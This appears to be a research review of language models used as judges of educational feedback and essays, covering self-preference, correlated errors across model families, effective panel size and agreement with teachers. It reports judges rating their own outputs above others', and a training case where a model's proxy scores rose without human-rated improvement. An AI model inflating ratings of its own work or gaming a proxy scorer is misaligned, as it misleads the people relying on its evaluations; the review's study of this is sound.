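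Pombal and colleagues also compared the two explanations for self-preference, using the nine judges whose weights are public. Among the texts each judge found most familiar, the ratio on programming tests was still 1.48, so familiarity could not account for all of the preference. Recognition explained more of it, as the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it correctly identified and 0.72 for those it didn't. The difference matters for choosing a judge, because a different model can't recognise the generator's text as its own but may still find it familiar. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be.

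Higher reasoning effort did not help here either. On the simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low effort and 1.60 with high, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.56 with low effort and 1.63 with high. These changes are too small, given the margins of error, to show an effect in either direction.

The most recent measurements come from *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which covers eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

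Removing the scoring criteria left the gap almost unchanged, at 1.26 places, and naming the author of each answer reduced it by only 0.09. Hiding the author's name from the judge is therefore not much of a safeguard. In simulated conversations with patients, the average gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Because every judge ranks the same answer, the comparison doesn't penalise a judge for writing good answers. But we can't tell from it whether the judge or the other seven are right. If a model rates a certain treatment as best, it will recommend that treatment when answering and rank the recommendation highly when judging. The researchers had not finished their comparison with physicians' ratings, and they did not use the correction for uncertainty described above. The result is good evidence that judges still favour their own answers, but weaker evidence that they do so because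 the answers are theirs.

### Scores for machine-written essays

There is less evidence on essays themselves. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bevilacqua and colleagues, which found that scoring systems based on language models tend to rate GPT-written text above human-written text. The 2026 paper doesn't report the size of the gap or whether the GPT-written essays were better. A model could also have this bias when grading essays but not when rating comments on them.

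*The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites a similar finding in medicine by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in which model judges favoured machine-written clinical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who had written the answer. Some judges gave high scores even to long answers that the researchers had paired with unrelated questions. This kind of preference would benefit almost any model that writes longer comments than teachers do, so replacing one judge with another might not remove it.

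The essay study by Inoshita and colleagues shows how easily this problem can enter research on student writing. They had GPT-5-mini write or revise thousands of essays, and used GPT-5 to measure their structure. If GPT-5 favours text from its own model family, this could have inflated the scores of the machine-revised essays. The researchers were aware of the risk, and based their main conclusions on how much the essays varied instead of how highly they scored. That reduces the problem, although a judge that gives nearly all machine-written text high marks would also make that text look more uniform.

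### Why feedback is harder to test

Researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own solution to a mathematics problem by looking up the answer. They can check some parts of essay feedback in the same way. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that judging a persuasive essay involves checking facts and logic as well as style. For example, a judge would be wrong to give the comment about Parks's flyers full marks for accuracy, regardless of its source.

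But no source can settle what the student should work on next. If a model recommends work on the argument and then rates that advice above a teacher's advice to check the source, it may be favouring its own advice or making a reasonable choice that other teachers would support. The same doubt applies to o1's ratings of programming feedback, which relied on its own reading of the guidelines.

The correction for uncertainty is also harder to apply. It requires a comment from another model, and someone has to decide that this comment is just as poor as the judge's own. For open-ended tasks such as translation, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* mostly relied on the majority vote of three other models. If those models share the judge's idea of a good answer, they will count some undeserved preferences as deserved.

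Expert ratings avoid that circularity, but experts disagree too. As in the Chatbot Arena example, a judge can look biased towards its own comments when those comments are usually good and the human verdicts contain mistakes. Averaging several experts' ratings would reduce the effect of each expert's mistakes. But if the experts are evenly split because they want different things for the student, more ratings won't show whether the judge's preference was justified.

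## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

Models from competing companies often make the same mistakes, so a developer who uses another company's model as the judge to avoid self-preference may still not get an independent check. The experiments in this section used exam questions, short texts and student essays, not feedback on essays. The two in which models scored student writing are the most similar to judging essay feedback.

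### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They ignored questions that both got right, because two good models will share many correct answers whether or not they have anything else in common.

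In the smaller group, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. In the larger group, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since exam writers usually include a wrong option that looks right. The result is still worrying for feedback, because both models could accept a tempting mistake there too.

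Using a different developer's model has limited benefit. Among the 71 models, having the same developer raised the match rate by only about 2 percentage points after accounting for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. In the larger group, though, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy. Choosing an accurate judge partly conflicts with choosing one that differs from the generator.

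Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, which is more like rating feedback. They calculated each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This is probably too high, because any quirk in the human rating affects both models' errors.

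To see how shared mistakes affect judging, the researchers used one model as the judge and treated its answers as the answer key for the others. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Suppose, for example, that a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and passes only answers that match its own. A weaker model gets 60 right and misses the judge's 20 along with 20 others. The judge passes the 60 right answers and fails the 20 wrong answers to questions it got right. On the 20 questions that both miss, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the judge passes another 12 and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets 90 right, including ten that the judge misses. It loses credit for those ten but gains credit for six wrong answers that match the judge's,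 so it scores 86 instead of 90.

A model that judges essay feedback reads a comment instead of comparing it with an answer key, so it could recognise good advice that it wouldn't have given. But the example fits Fiedler's finding that a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it is judging, and Kim and colleagues recommend measuring those rates separately for each pair of models.

### Similar models get higher scores

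Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They measured similarity with a version of kappa in which the agreement expected by chance is calculated from the two models' accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

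The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 hard exam questions in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. Nine judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

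Much of that correlation comes from accuracy, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. Squaring these values gives the share of the remaining variation in scores that similarity accounted for, about 12% to 42%.

The effect was large enough to reverse some rankings. The largest Qwen 2.5 model, acting as judge, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, where it got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%.

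Shared errors could produce this pattern without any favouritism, and familiar wording may also contribute. In either case, barring models from judging the output of models made by the same company would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### How many judges a panel is worth

If one judge might share the generator's mistakes, a developer could ask several and take a vote. How much this helps depends on how often the judges are wrong together. Record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right, calculate the correlation between these records for every pair of judges, and call the average r. For k judges:

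effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging k independent judges reduces the variance of the error to 1/k of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have a correlation of r, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of a single judge's. The formula gives the number of independent judges that would achieve the same reduction. With nine judges and an r of 0.391, that number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18.

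| Judges on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 2.52 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 |

However many judges a developer adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r. Halving the correlation between nine judges helps more than adding 91 judges.

The value of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four test sets were on language inference. For example, a model might have to decide whether "the boycott lasted a year" implies, contradicts or leaves open "the boycott succeeded". Each of these three sets had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In the fourth set, the models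 judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Vote of all nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inference, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Inference, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

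The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every set. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best judge, and a developer without them might pick a worse one. Still, the panel fell well short of what nine independent judges would have achieved. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, apart from one unstable method that helped on some sets and hurt on another.

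Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. On the first set, all nine judges chose the same label for 319 items, and that label was wrong for 9% of them. Kohli calculates that the error rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. A school could easily place too much trust in a piece of feedback because nine models approved it.

Using models from different developers made little difference here. The errors of two models had an average correlation of about 0.44 when the models came from the same developer and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93, apparently because the best models failed on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

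Human raters also share mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten of them would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, about twice the figure for the models. But he simulated these panels by drawing at random from the 100 human labels for each item, and the people who gave those labels had also determined which one was correct, so real groups of teachers could do better or worse.

Some of the models' errors were also more like minority opinions. In the first set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and for those items an average of 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

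*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the comparison to 32 models on the same kinds of inference task. By Kohli's measure, the 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 judges, no more than his nine models were. Comparing the models with the full spread of human answers instead gave a value of 2.3 to 6.5 people, depending on the task and the method. Kohli's measure records only whether a judge is wrong, so it treats two judges who make different mistakes on the same item as if they had made the same one. The finding of "two effective votes" therefore depends on this way of counting. Kohli also warns that correlations could differ for open-ended work, which would include essay feedback.

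### Judges that score learner essays

The most relevant comparison is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). One of its tests used 258 essays from ELLIPSE, a collection of writing by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion.

Four judge models scored the same essays. Three were the faster, cheaper models of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The fourth was Jev, TypeSafe's "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted score without an explanation. The researchers thought its different design might lead to different mistakes.

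| Agreement on the ELLIPSE essays | Average quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---:|
| Between two judges | 0.38 |
| Between a judge and the human score | 0.18 |
| Between the two human raters | 0.50 |

The judges agreed about twice as much with one another as with people. They also agreed more with one another than with people on the other six sets with graded scales, which covered chatbot conversations and answers to questions. Larger models and more reasoning didn't change the pattern.

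Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) had found something similar with older models in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 used nine criteria to score 141 literature reviews that graduate students had written in their second language. The models' scores agreed with one another more than with the human experts' scores in nearly every comparison, and apparently more than the experts' scores agreed among themselves.

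The gap on the ELLIPSE essays has possible explanations other than the judges sharing blind spots about student writing, and one of these accounts for most of the gap.

All four judges gave lower scores than the raters, by an average of 0.8 levels for Gemini and 1.2 to 1.3 for the others. A shared offset like this lowers a judge's kappa with the raters but not with other judges. Suppose raters give four essays 3, 3, 4 and 4, and two judges both give them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The judges' kappa with each other is 1, but their kappa with the raters is 0.33, even though everyone ranks the essays in the same order.

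Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by adding one level to every score. Jev's exact agreement with the human scores rose from 13% to 50%, close to the two raters' 51% agreement with each other. The judges' kappa with the human scores rose to between 0.31 and 0.48, about as high as their original agreement with one another. The researchers chose the adjustment after seeing the human scores, so it may work less well on new essays. Even so, the offset could explain nearly all of the difference between 0.38 and 0.18.

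Rounding made the judges' scores look further below the human scores than they were. Each human score was the average of two ratings, and the researchers rounded half levels up. This affected 47% of the human scores and raised them by 0.23 levels on average across the full set. Compared with the unrounded averages, Gemini's scores were still about half a level too low, and the other judges' scores were about a full level too low.

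The raters may also have followed conventions that were not given to the judges. For grammar, the rubric separates the levels by describing errors as "many", "some" or "minimal", for example, but it doesn't define how many count as "some" in the work of a teenager learning English. Trained raters had presumably learned this from practice. The judges had only the rubric and a sentence describing level 5 as "native-like facility".

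The results for individual traits fit this account. The judges gave the same cohesion score as the raters 36 to 45% of the time, about as often as the raters matched each other. The cohesion rubric describes features a reader can identify, such as transitional words. For grammar, the judges matched the raters 0.4 to 19% of the time, while the raters matched each other 50% of the time. Nobody has yet tested whether a clearer grammar rubric or some example essays would close the gap.

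However, Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, scored accurately without being given the conventions. With the same rubric and no examples, it matched the human scores 47 to 51% of the time, depending on how the researchers asked for the score. It may have learned the conventions from its training data, or even have seen these public essays before, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain its success.

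A common offset is easy to correct once a developer has some human scores. Without human scores, the developer would see judges from four companies agree, but couldn't tell that they rated the essays about a level lower than trained raters did. In the terms used for feedback, the offset looks more like a shared standard than a shared error.

The six sets other than ELLIPSE provide better evidence of shared errors. The researchers compared how often the three language models repeated Jev's wrong scores with the rate expected if the judges had the same general tendencies but erred independently. The models repeated Jev's errors 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on those six sets, but only 9 points more often on ELLIPSE. Across all seven sets, when Jev was most confident in a wrong score, the language models gave the same wrong score 96% of the time, compared with an expected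 50%.

Sometimes the judges agreed with one another but not with the human label because the label was wrong, so these cases aren't shared errors. In one set, a ChatGPT answer claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three crowd workers rated the answer entirely accurate, but all the judges rated it partially accurate.

### What mixed panels can fix

The best-known argument for using judges from several developers is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). On six datasets of general text, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, showed less bias towards its own members' text, and cost less than a seventh as much. These results are consistent with Kohli's because Verga and colleagues compared their panel with a single large judge of the kind a developer might choose by default, while Kohli compared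 his with the best of nine judges, identified afterwards.

Averaging the judges' scores reduces a bias that only one judge has. Suppose GPT writes a comment, and a panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini rates it. If GPT rates its own comment 0.6 points too high and the others rate it accurately, the average is only 0.2 points too high. But if all three rate it 0.6 points too high because it is a long, neat list, the average is still 0.6 points too high.

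A panel also cannot remove a shared misconception, such as the one about "because", and it can do worse than its best member. On the ELLIPSE essays, the Decider's scores were 0.46 levels too low on average. Averaging them with the three language models' scores would have doubled the error to 0.92 levels.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for e-commerce data. Its panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was more accurate than any single combination, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The difference between these correlations is much larger than the one Kohli found, and the value of mixing models from different developers probably depends on the task.

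Taking more votes from one model adds very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes instead of one from a small Qwen model raised accuracy on a general benchmark from 46.3% to 48.2%. Judges from different model families still made correlated errors when they all used the same prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that, for ratings of sentiment and toxicity, adding a second judge reduced bias the most and each further judge, up to five, helped less. Panels did better when the judges also differed in other settings. A panel of two or three judges can therefore provide much of the benefit, particularly if they don't all use the same prompt.

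Replacing some of a panel's most accurate judges with weaker models can make the panel more accurate. Li and colleagues replaced one or two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its effective size by 25 to 56%, because the strongest models had been making many of the same mistakes. The researchers chose and tested the replacements on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on other items. They also needed human labels to find the best replacements, because without labels a developer can see that two judges disagree about a comment but not which of them is right.

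## Comparisons of model and human ratings of educational feedback

Only a few studies have had both people and language models rate the same comments on student work. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether a judge shares the biases of the model that wrote the feedback, but most were designed to answer other questions, and only some of the comments were about essays.

### One model as writer and judge

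The fullest comparison is from an introductory Python course at a large US university. Each question showed students a few lines of code and asked them to describe in plain English what the code does as a whole. Chen and colleagues took 90 student answers, six for each of 15 questions. Nine teaching assistants commented on 30 answers each, which gave 270 comments, and OpenAI's o1 commented on all 90.

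Three of the researchers then scored all 360 comments without knowing who had written them. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of 10, and used the median of their three scores as the human rating. o1 scored the same comments with the same rubric. The ranges below are quadratic weighted kappas.

| Criterion | Between two researchers | Between a researcher and o1 |
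|---|---:|---:|
| Acknowledging what is right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Identifying a flaw | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Guiding improvement | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Not revealing the answer | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Conversational tone | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Total score | 0.55–0.58 | 0.31–0.41 |

o1's lower agreement isn't evidence of bias by itself. Before the main rating, the researchers had scored 60 comments in three practice rounds, meeting after each round to settle disagreements and refine the rubric. o1 got the finished rubric but none of the discussion. A fourth person who had missed those meetings might have agreed less with the others too.

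The researchers gave o1's comments an average rating of 8.50 and the assistants' comments 7.91, a gap of 0.59 points. o1 rated its own comments higher than the researchers did and the assistants' comments lower, and both differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues show o1's averages only in a chart, but o1 must have preferred its own comments by more than 0.59 points, so the difference-in-differences is positive.

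The researchers also rated o1 above seven of the nine assistants, so some of its lead was justified. A developer who relied on o1's ratings alone would have correctly concluded that it beat the average assistant, but would have overestimated the margin.

### What could explain o1's ratings

The result may be self-preference, as Chen and colleagues call it, but a general preference for machine-written feedback would have produced the same result, because o1 was the only model that wrote comments. The researchers tried DeepSeek-R1 as a writer and GPT-4o as a judge, on 15 items each, before choosing o1 for both jobs. If they had kept those models for the full study, they could have separated the two explanations.

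o1 may also have been rewarding its own reading of the rubric. To earn both points for acknowledgment, for example, a comment has to recognise something important that the student got right, and o1 may have a lower bar than the researchers for what counts as important.

Some evidence for this explanation comes from o1's ratings of the assistants, which could not reflect a preference for its own text. The researchers gave one assistant, a co-instructor on the course, an average of 9.63 and a second 7.03, but o1 rated the two about equally. It also rated the second assistant above a third, to whom the researchers had given 8.67. The second assistant rarely mentioned what students had got right, which apparently lowered o1's ratings less than the researchers'.

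A simple preference for long comments doesn't explain this pattern. The co-instructor's comments averaged 65 words and the weaker assistant's 22, so a judge that rewarded length should have widened the gap between the two. Length could still have helped o1 a little, because its comments averaged 61 words and the assistants' about 35.

The blinding may not have been perfect either. o1's comments were longer than most and more uniform in quality, and the researchers had seen 30 of them during practice. If they recognised some of o1's comments and marked them more strictly, part of the measured bias would come from the researchers.

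Chen and colleagues warn that the bias persists when a different model is the judge. They base this on Wataoka and colleagues' research on perplexity, which used chatbot conversations. The programming study used only o1 as a judge, so it doesn't test this claim.

### Adding more writers and judges

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 make the same blinded comparisons of medical answers as specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, averaged 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Since all three models judged the same answers, a general preference for machine-written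 text can't explain why GPT-5.5 agreed so much less with the specialists.

The nearest equivalent for writing feedback used short stories, not student essays. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, had small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families write comments. A larger model from each family then compared the comments in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how much more often a judge chose a family's comments than the other two judges did:

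preference = (judge's win rate for the family) − (average win rate from the other two judges)

| Judge | Gemma's comments | Llama's comments | Qwen's comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

The Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points, while the Qwen judge slightly disfavoured its own. These effects are small, and differences of the same size appear between unrelated models. For example, the Qwen judge favoured Llama's comments almost as much as the Llama judge did.

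The measure can't detect a bias that all three judges share. If each of them chose Gemma's comments 10 points too often, every figure in the table would stay the same. The study also included no human-written comments, so it can't show whether the judges prefer machine-written feedback in general.

Five native English speakers with experience in writing or editing also scored 600 of the comments. Their agreement was fairly low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 (like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement). The judges' majority verdicts correlated at only 0.38 with the human ratings of how constructive the comments were. Even so, people and judges both rated a specially trained version of Gemma above Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. A panel of judges can apparently rank two systems correctly even when its verdicts on individual comments match human ratings poorly.

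The training of that Gemma model shows how a model's scores can improve without the feedback getting better. Stahl and colleagues rewarded Gemma with scores from three small models trained to imitate human ratings of earlier comments. One scored "priority", or whether a comment dealt with the story's most serious problem. The table shows the priority model's scores, averaged over three sets of stories.

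| Version of Gemma | Model's priority score (0 to 1) | Human priority rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.67 | 4.23 |
| Trained on all three criteria | 0.87 | 4.24 |
| Trained only to give usable suggestions | 0.83 | 4.45 |

Training on all three criteria raised the scoring model's rating for priority (how well feedback identifies what a writer should fix first) by 0.20 but barely changed the human rating. People gave a higher priority rating to the version trained only to give usable suggestions, which the scoring model rated lower even though it had learned from human ratings.

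### The same blind spot in several judges

*Large Language Models as Evaluators in Education* (2025) used more combinations of writer and judge models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote one-sentence comments on wrong answers to reading comprehension questions about children's stories. The answers were picked at random from the incorrect options on a multiple-choice test rather than collected from students. GPT-4o, two Llama models and two Gemma models then judged the comments on five yes-or-no criteria, and five graduate students in AI rated a sample.

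GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each judged their own comments and those of two other models, which is nearly the setup needed to test for self-preference. But the researchers were studying consistency, so they mostly measured how often the judges agreed with themselves and with one another.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote a comment asking a pupil to reread the last paragraph to see what a boy called Rudy was most excited about. Most of the human raters said the comment didn't diagnose the pupil's mistake, but GPT-4o rated it as doing so. The larger Gemma model gave the same rating, so self-preference may not explain GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also rated the comment as not encouraging, although most of the human raters found it encouraging. When it judged all five criteria at once, it gave its own comment 3 out of 5, one point less than the human raters did.

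The researchers told the generators the five criteria in one condition but not in the other. Without the criteria, human scores fell from a range of about 4–5 to about 2.5–4, but the model judges' scores hardly changed. Judges from three developers overrated the weaker comments, so switching from one of these judges to another would not have fixed the problem.

The model judges may have lacked information they needed. The paper describes their input as the story and the comment. If they didn't also see the question and the pupil's answer, they could hardly tell whether a comment gave away the right answer or identified the mistake. The human raters weren't teachers, so a teacher might have disagreed with both them and the models.

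### Choosing the better of two essay comments

In the FeedEval study, Chu and colleagues tested judges on essay feedback. GPT-5.1 wrote comments on essays by students in grades 8 and 10, using three prompts that differed in whether they included the essay's score and the rubric. Three teachers with master's degrees in English education then chose the better of two comments, for 150 pairs on each of three qualities:

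- specificity, or how well the comment refers to the essay
- helpfulness, or whether the student could use it to revise
- validity, or whether it matches the rubric's description of the essay's score

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same pairs, as did four small models that the researchers had trained for the task. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the teachers. For the two large models, it gives results from the best of four prompts.

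| Judge | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Small Llama, before training | 40.4% | 26.2% | 51.3% |
| Small Llama, after training | 82.0% | 86.4% | 83.5% |

The test measures whether a judge can tell a better comment from a worse one. It does not measure whether GPT-5.1 favours its own text, because GPT-5.1 wrote both comments in every pair and any such preference would apply equally to both.

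On helpfulness, the large models did even worse than the percentages suggest. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that one of the two possible answers was correct for about 74% of these pairs, so a judge that always gave that answer would have beaten both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.11 between GPT-5.1 and the teachers and about 0.24 for Gemini, compared with 0.62 for the trained Llama. With 150 pairs, the difference between GPT-5.1 and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

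GPT-5.1's difficulty probably didn't come mainly from judging its own work, since Gemini hadn't written any of the comments and also struggled. The two models may judge helpfulness by similar criteria that differ from teachers' criteria, or they may make different mistakes. To find out, we would need to know how often they chose the same wrong comment.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 pick the best and worst of eight comments it had written on each aspect of an essay. They used the two sets to train models that score essays. Training on the "best" comments instead of the "worst" improved the models' agreement with human scores by only about 0.5%. When the trained Llama picked the comments, the improvement was 1.6% for one scoring model and 3.2% for another. A developer who asks GPT-5.1 to filter its own feedback may therefore gain very little.

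### Where the trained evaluators got their standards

The trained models' high agreement with the teachers looks like a solution to the problem, but it depends on how the researchers defined good feedback. To create training data for specificity, they had GPT-4o find the passages in each essay that a comment referred to. They then combined two shares, "faithfulness" (the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay) and "coverage" (the share of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to):

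specificity = 2 × faithfulness × coverage / (faithfulness + coverage)

Suppose the boycott essay has 20 sentences and a teacher comments only on the one about Rosa Parks's flyers. The comment's faithfulness is 1 and its coverage is 0.05, so it scores 0.10. A comment that mentions ten sentences, none of them important, scores 0.67. By this definition, a teacher who focuses on the most serious mistake writes worse feedback than a model that mentions everything.

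Chu and colleagues gave the teachers a similar definition, based on whether the comment referred to several parts of the essay in a balanced way. The teachers' agreement with the trained models therefore shows that both could apply the same definition, but not that teachers would choose it themselves. The instructors in the study by Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues probably wouldn't have chosen it, since the models' comments matched theirs less well as the lists got longer.

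The training data for helpfulness contained a more direct source of bias. The researchers had GPT-5.1 revise 45 comments written by people and always labelled the revision as better. This trains the evaluator to prefer GPT-5.1's wording to a person's. The effect was probably small, because the full set had about 14,000 pairs, but doing this on a larger scale would build the bias into the evaluator.

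To check whether relying on OpenAI's models caused problems, Chu and colleagues rebuilt the specificity data with Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4o. The new evaluator agreed with the teachers on 80.0% of pairs, compared with 82.0% for the original, and the two evaluators agreed with each other on 82.4%. They concluded that the choice of model doesn't significantly bias the evaluator.

This is reasonable evidence that the specificity scores don't reflect a quirk of GPT-4o. But matching a comment to passages in an essay is the most mechanical of the three tasks, and the researchers didn't repeat the check for helpfulness or validity. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama also can't reveal a bias that both models share.

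The two evaluators appear to have shared many errors. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20, or about 69% of pairs. They agreed on 82.4%, which means both were wrong on about 10% of pairs, compared with the 3.6% that independent mistakes would have produced. This assumes that all three percentages come from the same pairs. Some overlap is expected because both evaluators started from the same small Llama model and learned the same definition, and some of the "errors" may have been the teachers' mistakes.

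Wang and colleagues used a similar standard in their study of graduate students' literature reviews. They measured the quality of comments by having a language model extract the problems each comment identified, then checking whether the comment was specific and offered a correction. When asked about one criterion at a time, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 identified an average of six to eight problems per comment, while the three main human assessors averaged 1.3 to 3.8. The researchers concluded that the models could be more specific than people, and potentially more helpful.

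To check the measure, the researchers asked another model, OpenAI's o1-mini, to rate how specific and helpful the comments were. Its ratings mostly rose with the number of problems identified. People confirmed that the extraction was accurate, but nobody with teaching experience rated whether the longer lists were better feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that a large manual evaluation is still needed. If models share a preference for thoroughness, we would expect o1-mini to rate longer lists higher whether or not the comments help students.

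### Testing comments by revising the essay

One way around this problem is to test whether essays improve when writers follow the feedback. Chu and colleagues had two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, act as students and revise essays using whichever of eight comments the trained evaluators had rated highest or lowest. The highest-rated comments led to larger improvements, as measured by a model trained to score essays. When GPT-5.1 rated the comments instead, the ones it rated highest didn't consistently improve essays more than the ones it rated lowest.

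Human experts confirmed part of this result. They compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the one based on the highly rated comment 70.3% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that the trained evaluators can identify useful feedback, because the experts judged the essays without relying on the evaluators' definition of a good comment.

But a small language model doesn't respond to feedback as a student would. It isn't discouraged by a long list of comments, and it learns nothing it could use in its next essay. It also benefits most from being told exactly what to change. A student could learn a lot from the human evaluator's question about Parks's flyers, but a small model without the source could do almost nothing with it. A test of this kind might therefore favour comments that do the student's thinking.

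The comparison also used the best and worst of eight comments, which should be the easiest to tell apart. The experts gave even the highly rated comments an average of only 3.02 out of 5 for matching the rubric, although this was one of the qualities the evaluators had selected for.

### Earlier studies with GPT-4 and Mistral

In *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to rate its own and teachers' comments on wrong answers to maths questions. GPT-4's comments averaged 0.94 out of 1, and the teachers' averaged 0.73. The researchers thought GPT-4's score might be inflated because the model was likely to judge that its own comments met the criteria.

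More than half of the gap came from tone. GPT-4 rated all of its own comments as encouraging, but only 41% of the teachers'. This was partly because the teachers had written their comments without the rubric in mind. When the researchers read GPT-4's comments, they found that it often avoided mistakes by not saying clearly what the student had done wrong. Its scores didn't reflect this weakness.

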